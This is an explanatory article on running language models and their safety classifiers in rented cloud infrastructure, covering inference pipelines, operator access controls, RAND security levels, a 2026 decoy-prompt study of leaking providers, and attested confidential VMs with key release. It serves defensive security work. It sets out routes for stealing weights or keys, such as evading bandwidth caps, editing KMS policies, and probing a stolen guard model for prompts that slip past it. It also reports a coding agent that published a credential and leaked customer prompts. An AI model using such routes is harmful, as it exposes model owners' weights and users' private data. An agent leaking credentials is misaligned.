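# Running language models and their safety filters in the cloud: virtual machines, processors and the protection of weights and data

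## How a moderated language model runs on rented machines

A hosted language model is a large neural network that runs on servers in a data centre and answers requests over the internet. The model is made up of weights, which are numbers learned during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's involvement or restrictions. Running a trained model is called inference. Most commercial services also moderate prompts and answers with safety classifiers. These are models that run beside the main model, check whether a prompt or an answer breaks a rule, and can stop a request. The hardware for all this is expensive, and the company that trained the model often rents it from another company.

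### Three parties and two kinds of service

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes three parties. The model owner holds the weights, usually because it trained them. The data owner sends the prompts and receives the answers. The service provider runs the machines. One organisation can fill two of these roles. Google is both model owner and service provider when it runs its Gemini models on its own servers, and a hospital that installs an open model in its own server room is both data owner and service provider.

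A service provider can rent out machines, storage, private networks and a service for keeping encryption keys, and leave the model owner to build an inference service on top. Or it can sell inference itself through an API (application programming interface), an address where a customer's software sends a prompt and gets an answer back. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells inference this way through Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies the model owner's software into accounts that AWS owns and operates, one for each model owner in each region. The model owner has no access to those accounts, so it sees no logs, prompts or answers. Microsoft has a similar arrangement for OpenAI's models, which run inside its Azure cloud and exchange nothing with OpenAI's own services.

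Who has to trust whom depends on whether the cloud company sells machines or inference. If the model owner rents machines and runs the service itself, the data owner must trust both the model owner and the cloud company. If the cloud company sells the inference, the data owner doesn't need to trust the model owner, but the model owner must entrust its most valuable asset, the weights, to the cloud company. Large developers use more than one cloud company. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reports that in November 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier developer with partnerships across AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. The weights are only as safe as the least secure of these sites, because a thief needs only one copy.

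### The machine and its memory

A cloud customer usually rents a virtual machine (VM), a software-defined computer that has its own operating system but shares a physical server, or host, with other VMs. Software called the hypervisor runs on the host beneath the VMs. It creates them, keeps them apart and allocates their memory. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can therefore also read that memory, and so can an administrator who controls the hypervisor.

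The server's general-purpose processor, the CPU, is too slow for the arithmetic of a large model, so an accelerator does it. An accelerator is a chip built for neural network arithmetic, such as an NVIDIA GPU, a Google TPU or an AWS Trainium chip. It has its own fast memory and connects to the CPU through a link, commonly PCIe, the standard connection that network cards also use. The weights cross this link when the server starts, and every prompt and answer crosses it after that.

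The number of accelerators a model needs depends first on the memory its weights take up, which is the number of parameters (another word for the weights) times the bytes each one occupies. At the common size of 2 bytes, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB for its weights alone. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has 80 GB, so the operator must split the model over at least two of them. A guard model, which is a safety classifier that runs as a separate model, is often far smaller. One with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB and easily fits on a single chip. vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, the documentation of a popular open-source program for serving models, uses the example of a model with 405 billion parameters. Its weights take about 810 GB, or roughly 50 GB on each of sixteen H100s. Storing each parameter in 1 byte halves the memory the weights need but may make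 the answers worse.

The key-value cache, or KV cache, takes up space in the rest of the memory. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and computing each new token involves all the earlier ones. The accelerator stores intermediate results for those earlier tokens in the cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Each conversation has its own cache, which grows as the conversation does. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026), a paper from a chip start-up, gives figures for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Each new token takes about 1.72 billion multiplications with the weights. At a context of about 16,000 tokens, the calculations with the cached results add another 1.88 billion, more than the weights require.

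A general-purpose accelerator also has to fetch the weights and the cache from its memory for every token, and operators spread this work by serving several users in the same pass, which is called batching. In Manohararajah and Thangarasa's measurements, one NVIDIA B300 running the same small model generated 445 tokens a second for one user and 2,346 a second in total for sixteen. Energy per token fell by about two thirds, but each user waited three times as long between tokens. Few operators will turn down a fivefold gain in output. Batching also affects privacy, because it puts many strangers' conversations in the memory of one chip at the same time.

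### One request from client to log

Suppose an employee types a question into a company's application, which sends it to a hosted model. The prompt starts as readable text on the client, which is either the employee's device or the company's own server. The client encrypts the prompt with TLS, the protocol that also protects ordinary web traffic, so the networks in between carry only scrambled data, and they don't carry the model's weights.

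TLS protects the prompt only until it reaches the service. There a CPU machine, the API server, receives the decrypted request and runs most of the surrounding logic. It also tokenises the text, cutting it into tokens and replacing each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Tokenisation does not keep the text secret, because anyone with the vocabulary can turn the numbers back into words. The API server holds prompts and answers in readable form, but it does not need the weights.

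The safety filter checks the prompt next, either before the main model starts or while it is starting. On Azure, Microsoft evaluates prompts and answers in real time against thresholds for harmful content, and its classifiers don't store the text. Where the check runs depends on the kind of classifier. A guard model can share a server with the main model or run on its own machine, which then also needs the prompt in readable form. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* identifies two places where its service must handle user text in the clear, the API server and the inference server. A guard model on separate hardware would add a third. That machine also holds the guard model's weights, which should be protected too, because an attacker with a copy could search at leisure for prompts that get past it.

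The inference server uses the model's weights to process prompts. It consists of a CPU host and one or more accelerators. In vLLM, a process called the engine core runs on the CPU, decides which requests go into each pass and tracks the KV cache. A separate worker process for each GPU loads that GPU's share of the weights and runs the computation. In the standard set-up, a server with four GPUs runs six processes: one API server, one engine core and four workers. The API server can be a program on the same machine, as it is here, or a separate machine. The weights may arrive from storage as encrypted files, but in an ordinary deployment the host decrypts them before passing them over the link to the accelerators, so they are readable in the host's memory for a while.

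Inside the accelerators, the model first processes the whole prompt, which fills the KV cache, and then produces the answer token by token. While the service runs, accelerator memory contains the weights, the caches of all current users and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes for each token. None of this is encrypted in an ordinary deployment. If the operator has split a model over several chips, the connections between them also carry intermediate values. Anthropic notes that the weights go only to the inference server. This makes them in one respect easier to guard than the prompts, which have to be readable in several kinds of places.

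The new tokens return to the CPU, which converts them to text and streams them to the client. Red Hat (2025), a software company that contributes to vLLM, points out that an H100 can finish a step of an 8-billion-parameter model in about 5 milliseconds, so fast that the CPU's share of the work becomes a noticeable part of the wait. Because the CPU handles the text before and after the accelerator runs, a design that protects only the accelerator leaves that text exposed.

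A service that filters an answer while streaming it must either delay the text or let users see some of it unchecked. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both options. In the default mode, the service holds back each piece of the answer until the filter has scanned it. In the alternative mode, it sends each piece at once and scans in the background, so a user may read some harmful text before the filter blocks the rest. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier that reads the prompt first, then reads the answer in batches of tokens while keeping the prompt in context. It adds a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations instead of its text. OpenAI also runs classifiers on the activations of two of its GPT-5.6 models, and these classifiers can stop an answer midway.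 A probe needs activations, which arise only on the accelerators that run the main model, whereas a guard model that reads text can run on any machine that receives the text.

After the answer is sent, the service provider may keep the exchange to look for abuse, and the rules differ by model even within one cloud. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for storing traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days if a classifier has flagged it. To use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, customers must ordinarily agree that AWS may keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days and review them, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic does not receive these records. For many other models, customers can have zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts and answers after serving a request. Microsoft may store a sample of flagged exchanges for authorised employees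 to read, unless it has approved the customer for an exemption.

Customers also make copies of prompts and outputs, and AWS advises Bedrock users to turn on logging of both. A company that has negotiated zero retention with its provider can therefore still have every prompt stored in its own cloud account, where a careless access rule would expose it. The logs contain no weights and are normally encrypted on disk, but whoever controls the key can read them.

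### Where encryption stops

Security engineers sort data into three states, described in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry group of chip makers, cloud companies and software firms. Data at rest is in storage, data in transit is crossing a network, and data in use is being worked on by a processor. Encryption at rest and in transit is now routine, and protects the weights file on the disk and the prompt crossing the network. While in use, the same data traditionally sits unencrypted in memory, where the host's operating system, the hypervisor and anyone with privileged access to the machine can read it, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains. A cloud company that encrypts all the data it stores and sends can therefore still be technically able to read every prompt.

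During inference, the accelerator performs a long series of multiplications and additions on the actual values of the weights and inputs. Ordinary encryption scrambles those values, which makes arithmetic on the result meaningless. Homomorphic encryption does allow calculation on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not yet usable at the scale and speed that AI inference requires. The Confidential Computing Consortium adds that a typical homomorphic scheme hides the data but cannot by itself guarantee that the machine performed the right operations. The weights and the prompt therefore have to become readable somewhere, and the practical question is how small and well guarded that place can be.

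Hardware makers offer the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operating system and hypervisor cannot read. It is meant to keep outsiders from viewing or altering the data inside and from altering the code that processes it. A virtual machine that runs entirely inside a TEE is called a confidential VM. For language models, the protection must also cover the accelerator, which not every chip supports.

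An isolated area is of little use if a remote customer cannot tell it from an ordinary server, so the hardware provides attestation, a signed statement of which code and settings the machine is running. The customer, or a service acting for them, sends a fresh challenge, and the hardware signs it together with measurements of the loaded software. The customer or service then compares those measurements with the expected values before releasing any secret, such as the key to the weights.

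There are three options for whom to trust with the weights and the prompts. The parties can trust the operator, meaning the company that runs the service and its staff, and rely on access rules, contracts and limits on what may leave the network. They can trust the chip, and release weights and prompts only to machines that have passed attestation. Or the customer can run the model on its own machines, which keeps the prompts under its control, but the model owner must then send the weights to machines it does not control, so the question of whom to trust with them remains. These options differ on five points: what resources moderation requires and which machine can run it; whether different processors give matching outputs and support isolation equally well; how much isolation slows the system and how much hardware it uses; whether it withstands a determined attacker, whether through software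 or physical access to the servers; and whether anyone can still detect misuse when the operator cannot read the traffic.

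## Relying on the operator: access controls and limits on outgoing data

People who would trust the operator point out that a well-run cloud company can already limit privileged access to very few staff, require a second person to approve anything sensitive, record every access for auditors and monitor its networks for unusual transfers. These controls don't require a special chip, so they work on a TPU or a Trainium as well as on an NVIDIA GPU. AWS makes this case for its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath EC2, its service for renting virtual machines. AWS says the protection is "inherent to any Nitro-based Amazon EC2 instance", and customers don't have to change their code to get it.

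An operator that can read the traffic can also investigate abuse. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), some serious risks "may only become visible across multiple interactions". A company that can review an account's history is better able to detect them.

### Which attackers the controls have to stop

Whether access controls are good enough depends on who is trying to get past them. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, drew up the usual scale in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The team interviewed 32 experts, fourteen of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and collected 38 distinct ways of getting at a model's weights, by the count in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A route made the list if the team found evidence of real use, if most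 of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The experts then estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. From this work came five security levels:

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
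| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those services |

The levels are points on a continuum, and their wording gets more cautious towards the top. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard from May 2026, describes an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly thwart" an attack by adversaries whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. Insiders appear at SL3, so an operator has to defend against its own employees well before it has to defend against a foreign government that has made it a main target.

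RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who has them needs only the model's architecture and inference hardware to run it. The report cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, while running a stolen model had an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. RAND also counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. A Meta model leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024, both without anyone having to break into a data centre. Meta had given its weights to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer.

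Developers seldom rate their own security on this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that its own "ASL-3" security standard was in effect, with two-person authorisation for access to weights and early limits on outgoing bandwidth. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and most employees. It doesn't cover states that single out the company, and a revision that month also excluded sophisticated insiders. This is close to SL3, but without protection against the most dangerous insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework does use RAND's scale, recommending levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do, but these recommendations don't show what level the company has reached.

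SL5 was still a goal in 2026. The draft standard is a first revision, and IFP, an American think tank, has published a proposal by members of the RAND team for a national "sprint" to reach SL5. Both suggest that no large developer had reached it yet.

The law is vaguer than either. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. Neither law specifies a RAND level, a bandwidth limit or a type of hardware.

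### Shutting out the cloud's own staff

AWS designed Nitro to stop its own administrators from reading customers' memory through the hypervisor. Separate cards handle networking and storage, a security chip protects the server's firmware, and the hypervisor does little more than divide up processors and memory. Staff manage the servers through a fixed set of commands. According to AWS, there is "no mechanism for any system or person to log in" to the host servers or to read the memory of a customer's machine. AWS has written these restrictions into its service terms, so a customer could sue over a breach.

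Rules against misusing access work only if every administrator follows them every day. If the access doesn't exist, a thief gains much less from a bribed or careless employee. Outsiders still need a way to know that AWS built what it describes.

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the architecture of its Nitro System as part of a pledge to be more open about how its services work. The review, carried out in the last quarter of 2022, focused on specific claims AWS had made about the security of Nitro's programming interfaces (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). NCC found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise AWS security claims", as quoted in FAUN.dev's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. An architecture review judges whether a design would do what its maker claims, but it doesn't show that the particular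 server holding a customer's weights today follows that design. The review is also about four years old.

AWS seems aware that customers need more than its word. In a conference presentation, AWS (2026) called claims without assurance "veneer security" and cited the NCC review, the service terms, a 2022 design paper and a newer component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, as its own evidence. The engine is the part of the hypervisor that keeps virtual machines apart, and AWS has written computer-checked proofs that parts of the engine's code meet their specification. AWS describes this as a starting point and plans to extend the proofs and let third parties inspect them along with the source code. Such proofs would rule out whole classes of bugs, but they don't show which version of the software AWS chooses to load, so customers also need attestation.

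AWS runs Amazon Bedrock on top of this infrastructure, so locking administrators out of the host doesn't control what Bedrock does with a prompt. AWS says that Bedrock follows a "zero operator access" model, with exceptions for abuse detection. Besides the storage and staff review that apply to some models, AWS may store and review an image sent to any model if a classifier finds apparent child sexual abuse material in it, and may report it to the authorities.

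There are good reasons for these exceptions, but they show that zero operator access is a policy about how AWS writes its software. AWS can build a path from a prompt to a human reviewer when it decides that one is needed, and the customer has to trust AWS to announce any change. Outside reviews don't remove the need for that trust, because the published ones cover the machines under Bedrock and not Bedrock itself. NCC did its Nitro work before AWS released Bedrock in 2023. NCC later reviewed EKS, a service for running packaged software, and when AWS announced the result, it listed several services that keep operators out. Bedrock was not on the list, but the list was only a sample, so the omission proves little.

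### Making the weights slow to steal

Access controls sometimes fail, but the size of a large model gives the operator another way to protect its weights. RAND points out that weights running to terabytes are easier to guard than most secrets, and that most people who use a model never need to read the weight file. The operator can give these users an interface that returns the model's answers, then limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

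Limiting outgoing traffic gives the operator more time to notice someone stealing a model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, takes up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary in a data centre, a thief can copy it in about 27 minutes. If the operator limits all outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte a second, the same copy takes about 23 days.

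The limit is practical because text takes up little space. At four or five bytes a token, the B300 that Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured with sixteen users produced roughly 10 kilobytes of text a second, so 1 megabyte a second could carry the answers of about a hundred such chips. But a service with ten thousand of them needs 100 megabytes a second, and a thief who took over that entire allowance could copy the weights file in under six hours. The operator therefore has to set limits for small groups of servers, or tie each group's permitted traffic to the number of answers it is producing.

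A thief can still get around the limit in several ways. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter loses some quality but shrinks the file to 500 GB, which can be sent out in under six days. The Mistral model that leaked was a compressed copy of this sort. A limit on each connection does little if the thief can open ten connections. The operator also has to exempt some transfers, because a new server can't wait 23 days for its copy of the weights, and an attacker who reaches the machines that distribute those copies can use the exemption. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

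Limits on outgoing data do not protect smaller secrets, such as prompts or the ideas behind a model. A thousand-word prompt is about 6 kilobytes and passes through a limit of 1 megabyte per second in a few thousandths of a second. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a follow-up on the methods and know-how that make models better, says that some of these can leak through "a brief conversation or an observed screen". Someone with a stolen login can also question the model through its normal interface and train an imitation on the answers, and these queries look like ordinary traffic.

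A cap on outgoing data protects large weights only by giving the operator time to notice a theft, so it doesn't help an operator that goes a month without checking its traffic.

### Insiders at the company that owns the servers

The operator runs all of these controls, so they may not stop one of its own senior staff. Critics have publicly challenged Anthropic's 2025 standard on this point. They note that Anthropic runs Claude on servers belonging to Amazon and other cloud companies, and that the weights have to be readable in memory while the model runs. They say an executive at one of these companies who wanted a copy could have someone go to a server and tap the memory, or make the machine write the weights to a disk. Anthropic promises in the standard to protect against corporate espionage teams, and the critics argue that it isn't keeping that promise. They add that Anthropic's own paper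 with Pattern Labs sets out what cloud companies would have to change before a developer no longer needed to trust them.

Defenders reply that almost all cloud customers have to trust their provider, and that security teams have long compensated by guarding the buildings, restricting who may touch a server, and auditing the provider's own precautions against insiders. The large cloud companies also run top-secret systems for the US government, which suggests that they know how to deal with disloyal staff. The defenders add that nobody in the dispute has named a control that is missing or has failed. The critics answer that Claude runs in ordinary commercial data centres, and that they know of no security professional who would expect memory there to be safe from the people in charge of the building.

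The disagreement is partly about whether an Amazon executive who steals weights counts as a corporate spy, whom the standard covers, or a sophisticated insider, whom it has excluded since May 2025. The critics have the better argument about physical access. Nitro keeps out administrators who try to log in remotely, but its published claims concern logins, interfaces and memory access through software, not attacks by a technician with probes and unlimited time.

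The defenders are right, however, that this theft is unlikely. An executive would need help from people who know which servers to open, a way past the cameras and access logs, and everyone's silence afterwards. Amazon would also lose many customers if the story came out, and as a large investor in Anthropic it would be harming its own investment. Ordinary data centres probably make this kind of theft difficult and risky, but not impossible. That may be enough for a developer whose standard stops at SL3, but it shouldn't be for one aiming for SL5, because a foreign intelligence service could recruit the same technicians and wouldn't be deterred by the harm to Amazon.

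### What two million decoy prompts found

There is little evidence in the insider dispute, but a test by the industrial security company Dragos has now provided a good deal about users' prompts. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that Dragos seeded two million prompts with canary tokens, decoy secrets that raise an alarm when somebody uses them. According to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, the company sent them to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained its own web links and working credentials, including keys to empty AWS accounts. Only someone who had read a prompt could try its key, so Dragos could tell which prompt had leaked.

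Attackers had broken into three companies that host models, starting in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. At the largest, the attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and they tested some of the keys within hours. Real customers' requests were passing through the same systems, so Dragos concluded that the attackers had almost certainly copied those too.

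*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches carried a zero data retention (ZDR) flag. The flag governs only what happens to the data after the server sends its answer, so an intruder can still copy the prompt while the server is processing it.

Data can also leak without a break-in. On one marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest reseller, a seller could switch on logging and keep customers' prompts. Dragos also found that one Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two thirds of those marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection". The Chinese developer MiniMax has since acknowledged that its security monitoring extracted links from forwarded requests, including ZDR requests, stored them and opened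 some automatically. It disabled the mechanism on the routes it had identified, and says it found no sign that the prompts themselves had reached third parties.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many inference providers, acted on the findings within days. On 22 November it announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints (each one provider's access point for one model) from ZDR eligibility. It removed some of these endpoints as a precaution, so the figure is not a count of violations. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems.

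Two further cases from the same month show how a retention promise can fail without anyone intending it. Together AI, another inference company, had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's AI coding agent published a credential that opened the store, and an intruder downloaded the samples. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a breach at Fireworks AI exposed some users' chats with the AI assistant of Notion, a note-taking service. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) adds that, by Notion's account, Fireworks had kept the data despite a contract for zero retention. Notion had no means of checking whether Fireworks was complying with the contract.

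These findings count less against trusting a large cloud company than the headlines suggest, at least for weights. Dragos measured the leakage of prompts, and hosts of this kind mostly serve open models whose weights anyone can download. It did not report a break-in at AWS, Microsoft or Google. Dragos advises customers to avoid resellers and deal directly with one strong operator, which leaves them fewer companies to trust. Hardware isolation did not guarantee protection either. NEAR AI admits in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder who exploited a flaw in its inference software on 8 November could have watched requests, including those in its confidential mode.

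The findings do weaken the claim that competent operators will notice trouble in time. Three hosts missed intruders that an outside company caught with decoys, and a bandwidth cap does not help an operator that fails to notice an intruder. The method is useful to both sides because it lets a customer test a promise that used to rest on a contract alone, and OpenRouter now plans to run such checks continuously. But a decoy exposes only a thief who uses it, so Dragos's count would not include someone who copies prompts to read about a planned merger and leaves the AWS keys alone.

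## Relying on the chip: attested virtual machines and key release

The person in charge of an access control can also switch it off. AWS can rewrite the software beneath Bedrock, an administrator can turn on logging, and a careless host can miss an intruder for months. Supporters of attested hardware want to remove these people's control over access. They would keep weights and prompts encrypted everywhere except inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and release the keys only to a machine that has proved which code it is running. No employee would have permission to read a prompt, so an operator who wanted to read one would have to break the chip or exploit a flaw in the code.

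The design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025 assumes that an attacker may control the network, the storage and every machine in the system, including the hosts on which the TEEs run. Each of the three parties also treats the other two as attackers. A system that relies on the operator can't meet this standard, because the design treats the operator as a possible attacker. Under the definition the paper adopts, reading the inside of a TEE should no longer be "an economically or logically viable attack", though it may still be possible.

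Irregular notes that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, wherever it is available, for the two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation give "stronger, auditable guarantees" than policy alone. Tetali concedes that appeals, incidents and software updates are still difficult to handle in these systems.

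Court orders are another reason to keep user data unreadable to the provider. In the copyright suit brought by the *New York Times*, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats. It responded with a plan to encrypt messages so that even OpenAI couldn't read them and therefore couldn't hand over their text.

### How the key reaches the server

The model owner first encrypts the weights, usually with two keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a second key encrypts the data key. The second key stays inside a key management service (KMS), which stores keys and controls access to them. The KMS handles only a few dozen bytes, even if the weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, and the encrypted file can be kept in ordinary cloud storage.

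When the server starts, it goes through a measured boot. Each stage of the start-up computes a hash of the next stage before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the input. These fingerprints go into the registers of a trusted platform module (TPM), a component that stores measurements and signs them. Software can't simply write a value into one of these registers. It can only extend the register:

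new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next stage)

The register's final value depends on all the stages and their order. An attacker who loads a tampered driver changes that value and can't set it back.

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the server then gets its key in six steps:

1. The program inside the TEE generates a one-time key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
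2. The hardware signs an attestation document containing the boot measurements and the one-time public key.
3. The program sends this document to the KMS, together with the encrypted data key.
4. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurements with the ones the model owner has approved.
5. If they match, the KMS decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the one-time public key and returns it.
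6. The program decrypts the data key with its private key, and then decrypts the weights, all inside the TEE.

The host carries these messages because the TEE has no other route to the network, but the host never holds a usable key. The one-time key pair is needed because attestation documents aren't secret. A thief who copies one and sends it to the KMS gets back a data key that only the original TEE can decrypt.

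The program that loads the weights isn't secret either. Anyone who has its image can inspect the contents, so the model owner must not hide a password or any detail of the model in it. A generic loader can also serve many models and rarely needs to change. But the loader has full access to the decrypted weights, so the scheme depends on it using them only for inference.

Other companies describe much the same mechanism. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a "key-release authority" releases model keys only to workloads whose attestation matches the model provider's policy. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* requires both sides to attest to each other before the TEE may download the encrypted model or receive the provider's key.

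The scheme does not protect the readable copies of the weights that training normally leaves in the model owner's storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying these copies after encryption, or training inside a TEE so that even the owner never has a readable copy. A thief can also take the encrypted file and wait years for a leaked key or a break in the cipher, so limits on outgoing data are still worth having.

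### Two ways to encrypt a prompt

An operator can protect the weights in this way and still leave the prompts exposed. In the simpler arrangement, the client encrypts the prompt with TLS, and the service provider decrypts it before passing it into the TEE. Encrypting the prompt again on the way in would achieve nothing, because the provider has already seen the text. The data owner still has to trust the provider.

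With end-to-end encryption, the prompt is decrypted only inside the TEE. The client requests an attestation document, checks it, and encrypts the prompt with the public key in the document. The client can instead use a key from a KMS whose policy allows only the approved program to decrypt the prompt. Either way, the answer is returned encrypted.

This is the same mechanism that protects the weights, but far more people have to operate it. A model owner has a few keys and a security team to look after them, whereas a service with a million users needs a million clients that check attestation properly and disconnect if the check fails. When a user types into a web page, the code that would do the checking normally comes from the provider whose machines it is meant to check. Companies can avoid this problem by installing separate software that checks every connection.

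The data owner also needs to know what the approved program does with a prompt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the data owner still has to trust the model owner if nobody outside the model owner's company can examine that program.

Anthropic has described a route for its own service that falls between the two arrangements. The request arrives encrypted. The API server decrypts it, turns it into tokens and encrypts it again, and the inference server passes it, still encrypted, to a protected program. A prompt is only as safe as it is at the weaker of the two points where its text is readable. Anthropic wants hardware protection at both, but it has published a design only for the inference server.

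### Who can edit the key policy

An attacker who wants a key from a KMS doesn't need to know a secret. It is enough to have authorisation under the KMS's policy, and somebody can usually edit the policy. Who that is depends on where the KMS runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places:

| Where the KMS runs | Who could misuse it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| In the cloud company's key service, under the model owner's account | Anyone who controls an administrator account there, and the cloud company itself | Very little, since some of these services can already check attestation |
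| On the model owner's own machine | The model owner's administrators, or an intruder on that machine | Building a secure KMS that checks attestation correctly and is reachable over an outside network |
| Inside the TEE | Only someone who breaks the TEE or its code | Building the KMS, and keeping the key when the machine restarts |

The cloud company's key service is the most convenient choice, but its protection depends on who can edit the key's policy. Suppose a model owner keeps its encrypted weights in AWS storage and the key in AWS's key service, with a policy that allows decryption only by an attested program. An attacker who tricks an administrator into giving up a login can find the encrypted file, look up which key protects it, add their own account to the policy and ask the key service to decrypt. The chip, the TEE and the attestation all still work, but the edited policy lets the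 attacker decrypt without them.

A dishonest administrator can make the same edit without stealing a login. The cloud company can in principle bypass the policy, because it runs the key service and has physical and network access to it. A developer that keeps its keys there still has to trust the cloud company with its weights, whatever chips it rents. The developer can restrict who may edit the policy and require a second person to approve each change, but these measures again rely on the operator's controls, this time to protect the key policy.

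Moving the KMS to the model owner's own machine removes the cloud company from the list. The model owner must then store keys safely and check attestation documents without mistakes, both of which are difficult. If the check accepts a bad signature, an attacker can start a malicious program and collect the key.

With a KMS inside the TEE, the key never leaves the protected area. RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. But some types of TEE have no lasting storage, so a key generated inside disappears when the machine restarts. The operator can keep one such machine running permanently, with the key in its encrypted memory. An ordinary power cut is then a serious problem because it erases the key, and a backup copy of the weights would also need guarding.

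Two precautions help in all three cases. The model owner can log every use of the key, so that an unexplained decryption stands out. For especially dangerous models, the owner can also keep the KMS offline and connect it only when a server needs to load weights. Keeping the KMS offline suits a stable group of servers that load the weights once and run for weeks, but is much less practical for a service that adds and removes servers all day.

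### Bringing the accelerator inside the boundary

The protection must also cover the accelerator, and the neatest solution is an accelerator that is itself a TEE. Such an accelerator keeps other software out of its memory, turns off debugging tools and performance counters, and signs its own attestation. NVIDIA says that each Blackwell GPU has a private signing key fused into it during manufacture, and that no software, firmware or host system can read the key. On NVIDIA's B200 and B300 systems, the protection can cover up to eight GPUs, and the links between them are encrypted.

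Data can reach such a chip by two routes. In the first, only the accelerator can obtain the key, so the CPU forwards encrypted data that it can't read, and the host needs no TEE. In the second, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the data, re-encrypts it for the accelerator and sends it across the link. Serving a language model normally requires the second route, which uses two TEEs, because the CPU has to convert text into tokens and back. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* describes a service with a confidential VM on the CPU, an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode, and an encrypted session between them.

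Many accelerators lack such features, but an operator can attach one to a protected VM instead. The CPU or hypervisor then allows only that VM to use the accelerator. It might, for example, reserve processor cores for traffic between the two and set up memory areas that one side can only write and the other can only read. A simpler version treats the whole VM as the TEE and the accelerator as one of its devices. This puts an entire operating system and its services inside the TEE, and any of them could contain a flaw.

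Attachment is weaker in either version, because the data crosses from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. Someone who can tap the link, or who controls the hypervisor that assigns the accelerator, may be able to read the data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that attachment "is not airtight". However, it lets a developer use the accelerators it already has.

### Anthropic's small trusted loader

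Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip and can't count on native support in all of them, so it has been working on a version of attachment in which most of the inference server stays outside the trusted part. This software is large and changes often, but under this design a fault in it cannot expose the weights. A small loader runs on a separate virtual machine, which the hypervisor isolates from the rest. The loader decrypts data, sends it to the accelerator, starts the computation and returns encrypted results.

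The inference server sends the loader programs to run, much as it would send them to a real accelerator, and Anthropic calls the loader a "virtual accelerator". The loader does not depend on the model's architecture, so engineers can change the model without changing the trusted code.

The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's secure build server, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code. An attacker who has taken over the inference server therefore also has to get malicious code past the reviewers or take over the build server. Without the signature requirement, the arrangement would offer almost no protection, because the attacker could have the loader run a program that copied the weights into its output.

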